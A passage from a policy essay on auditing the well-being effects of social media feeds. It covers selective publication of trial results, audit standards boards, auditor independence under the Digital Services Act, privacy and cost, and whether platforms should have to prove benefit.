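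Publication has to be compulsory because a company could otherwise publish only its best result. Suppose the video app has no effect on well-being, and the company runs ten separate holdouts with 5,000 people in each group. Chance alone will typically move each estimate about 0.02 standard deviations above or below zero. If the company publishes only the most favourable of the ten, it will report, on average, an improvement of about 0.03 standard deviations, which is as large as some of the real effects in the large trials of feeds. An auditor could prevent this by checking that the company assigned people at random, kept them in their groups and reported every result.

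The Institute wants platforms to use holdouts to pursue "long-term user value", but it leaves them room to choose how to measure it. A company could choose retention, and would then count a student as a success even if she stays on Instagram only because her friends are there.

Without common standards, a company can choose a lenient auditor. If only two audit firms in ten would pass the video app, the company can hire one of those two. This is one argument for a board that sets audit standards. The board could specify a minimum set of outcomes and baselines, define how large a harm must be to matter, and inspect the work of audit firms. Financial auditing already has such boards. The US Congress created one for auditors of listed companies after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

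A board could also do damage if people from the industry dominated it, or if companies improved the outcomes on its list and neglected the rest. It would have no special authority to decide how much more harm should count than benefit, but it could avoid that decision by requiring every auditor to report the weight on harm at which the verdict changes.

### Secrets, privacy, cost and the auditor's fee

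Companies object that audits would expose trade secrets. If the video company published its ranking weights, rivals could copy them and spammers could exploit them. This is a good reason to let auditors inspect the weights in confidence, but it hardly applies to the ranking's effects, because a rival can't rebuild the feed from the fact that its viewers sleep ten minutes less.

Privacy is a stronger objection. A file that linked a teenager's late-night viewing to her depression score could hurt her badly if it leaked. Auditors can reduce the risk by asking for consent, analysing the data on secure systems and publishing only totals. These safeguards can make the results less accurate, which may be acceptable as long as the auditor discloses it.

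Large companies can afford a trial more easily than small ones. A trial that can detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations needs about 12,600 people in total. If surveying each of them cost $20, the trial would cost $252,000, which is trivial for TikTok but could close a two-person start-up. A size threshold, such as the EU's 45 million users, is one way to spare small companies this cost. Small companies with similar products could also share a trial.

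The hardest problem is that auditors usually depend on their clients for business. A firm that fails a platform may lose next year's contract. Under the Digital Services Act, the audit fee can't depend on the result, and the firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year. The platform also has to change auditors after ten years, but it still chooses and pays them.

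The Meta settlement does better by giving the states a say in choosing the auditor. A regulator could go further by picking an auditor at random from an approved list and paying it from a levy on platforms. The auditor would then have little to lose by writing a harsh report. It would still rely on the platform to disclose what there is to audit, so the regulator would also need the power to punish concealment.

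### If a law required proof of benefit

Almost all of these rules concern risk, harm or compliance. In medicine, by contrast, a drug company generally has to show that a new drug both works and is safe enough before selling it.

If the same rule applied to the video app, the company would have to say who was supposed to benefit, by how much and compared with what. It would also have more reason to run large trials, since an inconclusive result would keep the app off the market. But a social app may be nearly useless to its first thousand users and valuable once their friends have joined, so a trial before launch could miss its main benefit. A regulator could deal with this by granting a temporary licence for a few towns. Small benefits would still be hard to prove, because the makers of many harmless products would never find enough people for a trial large enough to detect such benefits.

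There is also a strong and more basic case against requiring a licence for every feed. Nobody has to show that a novel or a football match does people good before selling it. A regulator that decided which entertainment was beneficial would gain a great deal of power over what people watch and read, and in the United States a licensing law of this kind would probably face a free speech challenge.

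A narrower law could avoid most of these problems. It would require the largest platforms to measure benefits and harms against a stated baseline and publish the results, but they could keep operating whatever the average turned out to be. Only companies that claim a benefit would have to prove it, such as the maker of a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression. Under this law, Meta could still have dismissed Mercury's pilot as flawed, but it would then have had to run a better study and publish the findings.
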